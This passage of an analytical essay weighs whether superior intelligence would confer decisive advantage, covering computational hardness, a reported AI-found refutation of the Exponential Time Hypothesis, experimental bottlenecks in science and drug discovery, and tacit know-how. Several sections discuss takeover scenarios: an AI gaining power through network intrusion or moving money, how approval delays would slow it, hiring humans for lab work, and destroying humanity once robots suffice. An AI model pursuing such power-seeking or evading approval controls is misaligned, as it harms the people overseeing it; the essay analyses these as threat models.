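The hardness results apply to methods that must find the exact answer for every possible input, and real inputs are often much easier than the worst ones. Gwern reports that programs have found the shortest tour of as many as 85,900 cities. Another program solved an airport traffic planning problem that researchers had translated into 92.9 million logical rules on 417,476 variables, far too many variables to try every combination.

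Planners can also accept an answer that is nearly the best. A program can start with any tour, remove two of its legs, reconnect the pieces the other way if that shortens the trip, and repeat until no such swap helps. More elaborate versions work extremely well. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. His tour was 855,597 units long, and by June researchers had proved that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter, a difference of less than 0.01%. In May 2004, after computation equivalent to about 85 years on one computer, they proved that his tour was the shortest, so the last eleven months of work had not shortened the route.

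According to Gwern, by 2007 a known route through 1,904,711 places around the world was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, or 474 extra metres in every 1,000 km.

These near-optimal tours are strong evidence against the first step of the argument that intractability would keep AI weak. But they lend little support to the belief that superior intelligence would be decisive, because people found them with ordinary software. A superintelligent planner could not shorten the world tour by even 0.05%. Where good approximations are easy to compute, everyone can have them, and a smarter planner has little room to improve on them.

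Some problems are hard even to approximate. Suppose a planner cannot satisfy every rule on a list and wants to satisfy as many as possible. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that if a conjecture from 1990 is true, no method much faster than exhaustive search can always distinguish lists whose rules can all be satisfied together from lists where a certain fraction must be broken. Researchers could calculate how far a plan fell short of the best one for the Swedish tour, but nobody can do this for a business strategy or a military campaign, so the room for improvement there could be small or very large.

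Gwern's most practical suggestion is to change the problem. A warehouse robot may drive less skilfully than a person, but its owner can paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor so that it can always locate itself. Like controlling events instead of predicting them, this option is mainly available to those who already have power over their surroundings.

### Rivals with the same limits

If the usual conjectures about computational hardness are right, no agent can plan perfectly in every case. But one imperfect planner can still be better than another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, observes that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not the ability to solve every hard problem quickly.

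How hard a problem is affects how much an agent gains from an advantage in computing power. The table shows how much larger a problem an agent can solve exactly with a million times more computation.

| How the work grows with size n | Gain in the largest solvable size |
|---|---|
| n | 1,000,000 times larger |
| n² | 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | 100 times larger |
| 2^n | 20 more, for example from 40 to 60 |
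| 35^n | about 4 more |

Gwern disputes the third step. He argues that specialised hardware and careful programming can make one agent orders of magnitude faster than another, enough to double the size of the problems it can handle or multiply it by ten. The first three rows of the table support this. In the last two, "slightly larger" is a fair description of the gain, so for the hardest problems he has to rely on his other replies.

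A slight gain in foresight can be worth a great deal. A chess player who sees a trap two turns before the opponent does will usually win. If the odds of winning kept matching the ratio of computing power, as Jones found in Hex, a program with a thousand times its opponent's computing power would win about 999 games in 1,000. Machines beat people at Go even though it is at least as hard as the problems in NP, because neither side has to solve the game to win.

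Gwern's example outside games is shipping companies, whose profits are only a few percent of their revenue. A company with a 3% profit margin that cuts its costs by 1% raises its profit by about a third. But a planner can make such a saving only where its rivals still waste that much, and the world tour suggests that they can avoid this waste in pure routing.

He also applies the point to brains. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, yet people, unlike cats, have transformed the planet. Elephants have not, despite having three times as many neurons as people, so the effect of extra computation depends on what else an animal has.

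Gwern's point that small advantages compound counts against the fifth step. If one agent's resources grow by 1% more than its rival's in every round, it has 2.7 times as much after 100 rounds and about 145 times as much after 500, unless the rival adopts its methods. The sixth step fails if the number of AIs matters in itself. In Karnofsky's scenario, hundreds of millions of AI copies would each plan no better than capable people, but complexity theory gives no reason to think that they would achieve little together.

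Intractability can also protect the weaker side when that side gets to choose the problem. Encryption uses calculations that are easy for someone who has the key and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for someone who doesn't. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost nothing to the owner's work. A million times more computing power makes up for only 20 bits, and ordinary keys have 128 or more, so extra speed alone would not break the encryption.

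An attacker can still get around strong encryption without breaking it. Gwern lists US National Security Agency methods that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed, including implanting hardware in computers sent by post, stealing keys, exploiting software bugs and tapping the private cables between data centres. Intelligence is still as useful as before for finding a careless administrator, even though strong encryption makes it less useful for breaking codes.

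### A hardness conjecture overturned?

These conclusions depend on conjectures, and AI may have disproved an important one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n on/off switches obeys every rule in a list. Each rule mentions at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off ...". In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some constant c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

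On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found a method that takes only about

2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant. The multiplier of n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. The example has two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2" and "switch 2 or switch 3". Five of the eight possible settings obey both, but the rules share switch 2, so we can't count the two parts separately. The method adds a dial T that gradually replaces switch 2 in the second rule with switch 3. At T = 1, the second rule mentions only switch 3, so we can count each part and multiply. Three settings of switches 1 and 2 obey the first rule and one setting of switch 3 obeys the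 second, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The count changes along a straight line with slope −2 as T increases, so at T = 0 it is 3 + 2 = 5, the right answer. The full method does this with many switches and more complicated curves. The difficulty is keeping the parts small without needing too much information about the curve.

The claims have strong support, though as of early December 2026 Eurasia Review still described them as claims. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that both companies published versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Fortnow had not checked the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false, and Brunner and colleagues also treat it as false. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a well-known sceptic of the hypothesis,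 are helping organise an independent review.

A refutation would make no practical difference to planning for now. Even with C = 1, a problem with a million switches would take about 2^706,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000. Dias and Lima calculate that with C = 3, the method is guaranteed to beat trying every setting only for problems with more than about 10^126 switches. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. For problems with a limited number of rules per switch, they traced the constants in OpenAI's proof and found no guaranteed gain until the number of switches and rules takes more than a billion binary digits to write. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), written with Anthropic's Claude models, improves on Anthropic's method. But even in an easy case with only one rule per switch, the improved method's proven bound beats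 the best existing methods only above about 2^420 rules, which is again around 10^126.

The theoretical effects are larger but vary by problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the result would carry over to problems such as finding the fewest junctions from which cameras could watch every street, but would bring no evident gain where the chosen sites must also form a connected network. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The result also leaves open whether P equals NP and does not directly break existing encryption.

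Many other hardness results relied on the hypothesis, but Brunner and colleagues show that many of them still hold in slightly weaker form under the conjecture from 1990. That conjecture rules out methods that take 2^(n^c) steps for any c below 1, such as 2^(n^0.99). The new methods are too slow to contradict it.

The episode matters to the dispute about intelligence more as evidence about mathematical research than as a way to plan better. Specialists had worked with the hypothesis for 27 years without finding a method that broke it, so there was room for improvement in the search for algorithms, and AI systems seem to have used it. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that aimed for simplicity over speed, which fits Barak and Edelman's view that people can learn from discoveries they could not easily have made.

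## Can thinking replace observation and experiment?

A mathematician can check a new algorithm by reasoning alone, but checking a claim about cells, metals or people requires observation, because many incompatible accounts of the world are each free of contradiction. Writers on superintelligence disagree about how much observation it would need. In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), minds work out an unfamiliar physics from a few pictures and then outwit the beings who sent them. In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence alone cannot solve problems such as ageing, because experiments take time.

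### Three frames of a falling apple

In the story, people with an average IQ of 140 see distant stars brighten and dim in a pattern, one star each second. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid. After years of work, their two leading theories are that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives and refutes the automaton theory. After the third grid, physicists revise their equations for how the objects move. So even in the story, people need new observations to choose between their theories.

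Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely. He accepts that there is a theoretical limit to what can be learned from evidence, since one bit of data cannot, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

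This limit is high. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds about 7.4 million bits, far more than it takes to write down the equations of general relativity. But those bits help us choose between theories only to the extent that they depend on which theory is true.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal worked through what such frames could reveal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings on its skin shift in a way that suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can reveal acceleration. If the apple's height is y₁, y₂ and y₃ in frames a time t apart, its acceleration is

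(y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / t²

Any three heights fit some constant acceleration exactly, so it takes a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration really is constant.

More frames of the same kind would not show why the apple falls. It would fall the same way if the ground pulled on every object, or if the camera were aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton explained the fall by proposing that all masses attract one another, but a webcam could not detect this attraction between two apples. If they weighed 100 grams each and hung half a metre apart, it would move each apple about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and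 an enclosure to keep out draughts. Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's takes other special measurements, such as measuring how starlight bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree as it grazes the Sun.

titotal also shows readers one picture of an apple and one of grass, and invites them to work out how a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from the pair. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics, and the code behind them contains neither Einstein's theory nor Newton's.

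titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would have good reason to believe these theories. On a weaker reading, it would only have thought of general relativity. That is more plausible, because Einstein himself started from the fact that gravity and steady acceleration feel the same to someone in a closed room. But a theory on a long list of possibilities is useful mainly as a guide to what to measure next. titotal accepts that an AI could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same experiments, but not without them.

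The end of the story fits this view. The humans have half a billion years to think during what is three days for the aliens, but they still rely on experiments that the aliens did. They defeat the aliens by reading alien physics papers and sending instructions to alien laboratories that make the equivalent of proteins.

### Experiments that take their own time

Kelly expects AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no person would ask, but he denies that discoveries would be instant. Nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, so experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells, which run at their normal speed. Genewein and colleagues likewise warn that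 even a superintelligence might be unable to cure ageing.

Experiments on people also have to be large, because luck affects the results. Suppose that 12% of patients with some disease have a heart attack within a year, and that a new drug would reduce this to 10%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. The number of patients they need in each group is

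n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

The first bracket comes from the two error rates, and the second reflects how much the outcomes vary by chance. With only 500 patients in each group, chance would typically shift the difference between the groups by about two percentage points, as much as the drug does. A superintelligence analysing the smaller trial would face the same chance variation, and would also have to wait a year for the last patient's result.

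### What better thinking saves

An intelligent researcher can often choose an experiment that needs fewer patients. Suppose a drug lowers the rate of heart attacks from 12% to 10%. In patients with twice the risk, the same proportional reduction would lower the rate from 24% to 20%, and about 1,700 patients in each group would be enough to detect it.

A new experimental design can save much more time. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples is infected and each test takes a day. If all the samples are equally likely to be infected, testing them one by one takes about 500 days on average, whatever the order. But a researcher can give each sample a ten-digit binary number and mix ten pools. The first pool contains a little blood from every sample whose first digit is 1, the second from every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the tests are reliable, testing all ten pools at once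 identifies the infected sample in a day, because each result gives one digit of its number.

Better measurements can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. For an outcome measured on a scale, such as blood pressure, halving the random variation in the measurements cuts that number to a quarter. Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about, but the substitute may mislead them. Novartis's drug pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the drug did not reduce the risk of a major heart attack or stroke in a late-stage trial.

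Old data can replace part of a new experiment. If past records showed exactly how often untreated patients have heart attacks, researchers testing a drug to prevent them could skip the comparison group and recruit about 2,000 people instead of 7,700. This works only if the new patients, without the drug, would have had the same risk as the old ones, and reasoning cannot guarantee that.

### Answers that nobody recorded

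Some gaps in the evidence do not shrink as more data arrive. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) examines the gaps left by missing data. Suppose 60% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and half of them say yes. The true share of yes answers among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 30%, if all the others would have said no, to 70%, if they would all have said yes. Surveying a billion people with the same response rate would not narrow this range. American election polls now commonly get answers from less than 2% of the people they approach, so without further assumptions, an even split among those who answer is consistent with a true share anywhere from 1% to 99%.

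Clinical trials have a similar problem, because nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it. Assigning treatments at random solves this in an ideal trial, but real patients drop out or fail to follow the treatment. Researchers then need a different kind of data, or an assumption about the outcomes they could not observe. Stronger assumptions make the answers more precise but less credible. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine-learning systems will deal with this better than people do. Their judgement is about present methods, but the range in the survey example holds for any mind that has only those answers.

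They also reject the idea that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, which underlies Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this idea, because his ideal reasoner considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. A preference for simple laws has served physicists well, but it is a much weaker guide to why some people refuse to answer a pollster or what a drug does in the liver. Yudkowsky's example comes from fundamental physics, where a mind has the best chance of learning a lot from a few observations. A machine trying to gain power would also need to learn about organisations, people and perhaps diseases, where that chance is lower.

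### How much faster could biology go?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He suggests asking what else limits progress once intelligence is plentiful, and lists five factors. He thinks intelligence can find ways around most of them over time.

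| Limiting factor | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Experiments on cells instead of live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the data to choose between theories | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Thousands of processes in a cell affect one another | Tools that act on one part precisely, such as gene editing |
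| Constraints from people | Legal requirements for clinical trials | A better trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei estimates that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He attributes more than half of that progress to about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A few researchers make most of them, often repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different teams could work on them at the same time.

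These are reasonable grounds for expecting high returns, but some of the evidence has other explanations. Successful researchers attract money and good laboratories, which help them succeed again. Researchers spent part of the delay with CRISPR on experiments to find out what it does in bacteria. Amodei also imagines millions of AI copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so his estimate combines the effects of better thinking, speed and numbers. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the time a project needs today.

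### Choosing among tests

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turned the dependence on experiments into a mathematical model. An agent faces a pool of possible tests, and a share r of them would lead to progress. With probability β, which represents the agent's intelligence, it picks the best test. Otherwise it picks one at random, which is productive with probability r. Its chance of picking a productive test is therefore

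p = β + (1 − β)r

and it needs 1/p tests on average to make progress. The table compares an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9.

| Share of tests that are productive | Ordinary agent's p | Superintelligent agent's p | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 19% | 91% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 times |
| Almost none | 10% | 90% | 9 times |

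The speed-up cannot exceed β_high/β_low, which is 9 here, however hard the problem is. The speed-up is large only when most tests produce no progress, because otherwise the ordinary agent wastes little time.

Intelligence does not shorten the tests in Luuk's simulations. Even a perfect chooser (β = 1) needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery in the slow physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Most of that gap follows from his assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long, so the simulations illustrate the argument but don't provide evidence for it.

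The ceiling on the speed-up also depends on the assumed value of β. It is 1,000 for the least intelligent agent Luuk tries, with β = 0.0009, but nobody has measured β for human scientists. A more serious problem is that agents in the model can only choose among given tests and cannot invent more efficient ones. The researcher who pools blood samples finishes about 500 times sooner without being any better at guessing which sample is infected, and the model excludes gains of this kind. Luuk acknowledges that it also omits the reuse of earlier results and discovery by reasoning alone.

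Luuk accepts that trial and error can be fast when everything happens on computers. A machine that gained power by breaking into networks or moving money could therefore avoid most of the delay. He proposes requiring independent approval for critical actions, for example from several people or with a physical key. In the digital simulation, adding such delays reduced the superintelligent agent's speed-up from 8.6 times to 2.8. Suppose that the ordinary agent needs 90 days and the superintelligent one needs 10. With a 30-day wait for approval, they take 120 and 40 days, and the ratio falls from nine to three. The superintelligent agent still finishes 80 days earlier, so the delay would not reduce its lead in a race between the two, though it would give people more time to notice and stop it.

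### Proteins and drugs

AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that computation can replace many new experiments when there are enough old ones to learn from. Biologists can take months or years to measure one protein's shape, while AlphaFold often predicts one in minutes. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters had been adding to since 1971. By the time of training, the archive held well over 100,000 measured structures.

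Knowing a protein's shape does not tell researchers whether a drug that acts on it will help patients. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind that builds on AlphaFold, has raised at least $7.7 billion but has not yet tested a drug in people, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* (November 2026).

Other companies have got further. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Its developers used AI systems to choose both the molecule and the protein it acts on. They went from choosing the protein to having a drug candidate in 18 months, a stage that usually takes three to four years. Patients' lung capacity improved more at higher doses, but the trial had only 71 patients, and Singh says larger trials still have to confirm the result.

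As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The lack of approvals is weak evidence against such drugs, because the first AI-designed drug entered human trials only in January 2020, and trials take years.

Success rates in the early trials are more informative. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, and phase 2 trials begin to test whether a drug works. The blogger Dubach reports that a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-discovered molecules succeeded in 80% to 90% of phase 1 trials, compared with 40% to 65% historically. In phase 2 they succeeded about 40% of the time, which IntuitionLabs describes as close to the historical average. We would expect this pattern if AI could learn from existing data how to make a safe molecule, but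 not what causes a disease.

In more recent figures from PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (2026), companies built around AI advance 45% of their drugs beyond phase 2, against 29% for the whole industry. But 45% is not far above the earlier 40%, and most of the apparent advantage comes from comparing it with a lower industry average. The clinical data are also still limited.

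Some companies now use simulated patients to try to predict the results of clinical trials. KSL reports that the start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several important trials in advance, and was right about five of the first six. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 11% of the time, so six forecasts are too few to show much skill. Regulators approve only about 12% of drug candidates, so if companies could tell in advance which ones would succeed, they would need to test only about an eighth as many. Those drugs would still have to go through trials unless regulators came to trust the simulations, which they could do only by comparing many forecasts with real results.

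Automated laboratories could run many more experiments at once, and Amodei expects AI to direct both laboratory robots and human scientists. Suppose each test of a new compound takes two days because cells have to grow. One robot testing a million compounds one at a time would need nearly 5,500 years, while 10,000 robots would need 200 days. But ten tests that each depend on the previous result would take 20 days, however many robots there were. Many procedures also need hands-on skill, and someone has to build and supply the machines. An AI with no laboratory of its own would have to get people to do the work, as the humans in Yudkowsky's story got the aliens to.

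## Know-how that is not written down

Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people or organisations use but have not written down, and often cannot. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named the idea, and his *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) is a cyclist who can say that she knows how to ride, but not how she keeps her balance.

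Some sceptics about superintelligence argue that AI systems, which learn mostly from what people have recorded, would lack any skill that the record leaves out. If running a factory or a laboratory takes such a skill, a machine that has read everything would still have to learn it from people or from its own slow practice, however clever it is.

How strong the argument is depends on why nobody has written the know-how down. The table gives three reasons.

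| Why it stays unwritten | Example | How an outsider could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has thought to write it down, or somebody wants to keep it secret | Which wire in a machine has to be short | Ask the right question, or experiment |
| It is a bodily skill | Keeping a bicycle upright | Practise |
| Each member of an organisation has only a small part of it | Making extremely smooth mirrors | Buy the product, or repeat years of trial and error |

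In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Relational" knowledge is know-how that people could easily write down, "somatic" knowledge is bodily skill, and "collective" knowledge belongs to a whole society rather than to one organisation. His example of collective knowledge is the rules for using a language.

### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost at most about £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. But several people Collins spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. The successful laboratories had visited people with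 a working laser, telephoned them or taken on their staff.

Some of the missing details were easy to explain once somebody realised they mattered. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes what a circuit diagram leaves out. The diagram shows that a wire joins a heavy capacitor to an electrode, but not how long the wire can be. Someone with only the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the wire would then be too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laser would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

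Advice could also be too strict. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be extremely precise. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make, while an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. Scientists also held details back from competitors, and one admitted to Collins that what he told people was true but incomplete.

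Collins later decided that much of this know-how was relational. He had also accepted in 1974 that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without any help. His study is therefore good evidence that the documents were not enough for the people who read them, but weaker evidence that a much better thinker would have needed a visit. A cleverer reader might have worked out how a long wire affects a fast electrical pulse, which is ordinary physics. But one of the laser's developers told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked, so no reader could have learned from his articles how it worked.

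In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins adds that nobody managed to build the laser with help from a middleman who had not built one himself. A language model that has only read about a machine is in much the same position as the middleman.

Know-how can take a long time to spread, even among experts. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses. He attributes at least some of the delay to a lack of tacit knowledge.

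### Copying a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would have to reinvent part of their skill because they could not simply copy it from written records.

The two sociologists summarise their evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. In 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

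The Soviet Union also had to produce the material for its bomb in a country devastated by war, so missing know-how explains only part of its delay. Both countries eventually succeeded. Their history suggests that missing know-how can delay a capable newcomer by years, but not that it can stop one permanently.

Computers had not replaced experience in weapons design by the 1990s. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still needed human judgement, even with programs of up to a million lines of code. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

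### Mirrors that no employee can explain

Noah Smith uses the German company Zeiss as an example of know-how spread across an organisation. Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips, and they are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith claims that even the people at Zeiss don't know how the company does this. Each employee uses different small techniques, sometimes without noticing. He argues that China would have stolen the method if anyone could write it down, and would have paid former employees to explain it if they could.

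Hiring a few employees would give a rival only a small part of the know-how. Suppose the work depends on 200 techniques, each of which reduces the number of faulty mirrors by 2%, and each of 50 workers knows a different four. All 200 techniques together would reduce faults by 98%. A rival that hired five of the workers would learn 20 techniques and reduce faults by only 33%.

Smith infers the role of know-how from the lack of a successful copy, but that lack could have other explanations. A rival would also need special equipment, suppliers and customers willing to wait. If Smith is even partly right, however, a machine could not learn to make these mirrors by breaking into Zeiss's computers, because they do not contain the complete method.

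### Beginners in a laboratory

If written sources leave out much of what laboratory work requires, language models should help beginners less than their scores on biology tests suggest. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on tasks that modelled part of virology research. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of the time.

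| Result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The number of people who completed the core sequence differed by only one between the groups. So few completed it that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

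The researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered the chance of success, made no difference, or more than doubled it. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher in the group with models.

Some results suggest that tacit knowledge mattered. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. But the researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the beginners with only the internet managed it.

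The models also made mistakes about written knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' chats and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so missing hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what beginners could do with later models, although better advice does not guarantee better work in the lab.

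The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who can recognise bad advice and ask better questions, or about an AI that controls robots. An AI seeking power would probably rather work with experts or robots than with beginners.

### Learning by example

Polanyi's remark is about what people can tell, but a machine can learn from examples without being told anything. Collins could not foresee how anyone would put society's collective knowledge into explicit rules, but language models learned to write without such rules, as in Smith's example of cloud laws. Machines may be able to learn bodily skill the same way if they can get enough examples of it.

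Smith's proposal to record workers would supply such examples, and some developers already train AI on recordings of laboratory work. OhmyNews' *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* (2026), an article by a citizen reporter in South Korea, describes LabOS, a system that watches through a researcher's glasses and warns of mistakes before they happen. Its developers trained it on more than 240 videos and claim that complete beginners who used it for a week produced data as good as those of a researcher with ten years' experience. One of the developers judged the data, so this is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

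Robots can also learn manual skills from recordings of people performing them. In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a surgical robot had learned part of a gallbladder removal this way. It then did that part without human help on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, and succeeded every time. Surgery on living patients is harder because they bleed and breathe, but the robot had learned movements that no surgeon could fully describe in words.

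A robot can pass on such a skill more easily than a person can. If a skill takes 10,000 hours of practice, a thousand identical robots that shared what they learned could do that practice in ten hours, and later robots of the same design could start with the finished skill. A thousand human apprentices would each have to do most of the practice themselves. The robots' advantage shrinks if they or their workshops differ in ways that matter, which can be hard to see. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working TEA laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

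### Finding the tricks again

A machine might also rediscover a company's techniques through its own experiments. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply. OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments over six months, and a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. The cost fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

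People chose the problem and set the limits within which GPT-5 worked. The biggest improvement came when they gave it access to the internet and data analysis tools, but they improved two of the ingredients at the same time. The project shows that AI can help refine a process, but not how much of the saving came from GPT-5's choices.

Whether 36,000 experiments are enough to find the best settings for a process depends on how much the settings interact. Suppose a process has ten settings, and each has five plausible values. If the best value of each setting doesn't depend on the others, 50 experiments can find them all. If the settings interact so strongly that someone has to test every combination, 36,000 experiments cover about 0.4% of the 5^10 (about 9.8 million) combinations. Most processes are probably somewhere in between, so it helps to be good at choosing the next experiment.

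*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 such choices, taken from the records of real laboratories. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but rarely used it to choose the right experiment. They seem to lack the judgement that scientists get from experience. But the criteria are based on what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose points for a better idea.

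AI has so far helped much less with laboratory experiments than with desk work. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and only 1% in laboratory experiments. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar pattern in a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT.

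### Hiring people who know how

A machine can use know-how without acquiring it. A chip company buys Zeiss's mirrors through its suppliers and doesn't need to know how to polish them. An AI with money could likewise pay skilled people to do what it can't do itself. Some of this work is already easy to order by computer. According to R&D World, Ginkgo's customers can describe an experiment in plain language and immediately get a price for having the company's robots run it.

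An AI that relied on hired skilled workers would need them to keep working for it, and some of them might notice what they were helping to do. It would also have a reason not to harm people too soon. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue, about weapons designers, that unwritten know-how is lost when the people who have it die. An AI that destroyed humanity before machines could make mirrors, chips and power equipment could not replace its hardware. This protects people only until machines have learned those skills, and companies that record their workers to train robots are bringing that time closer.

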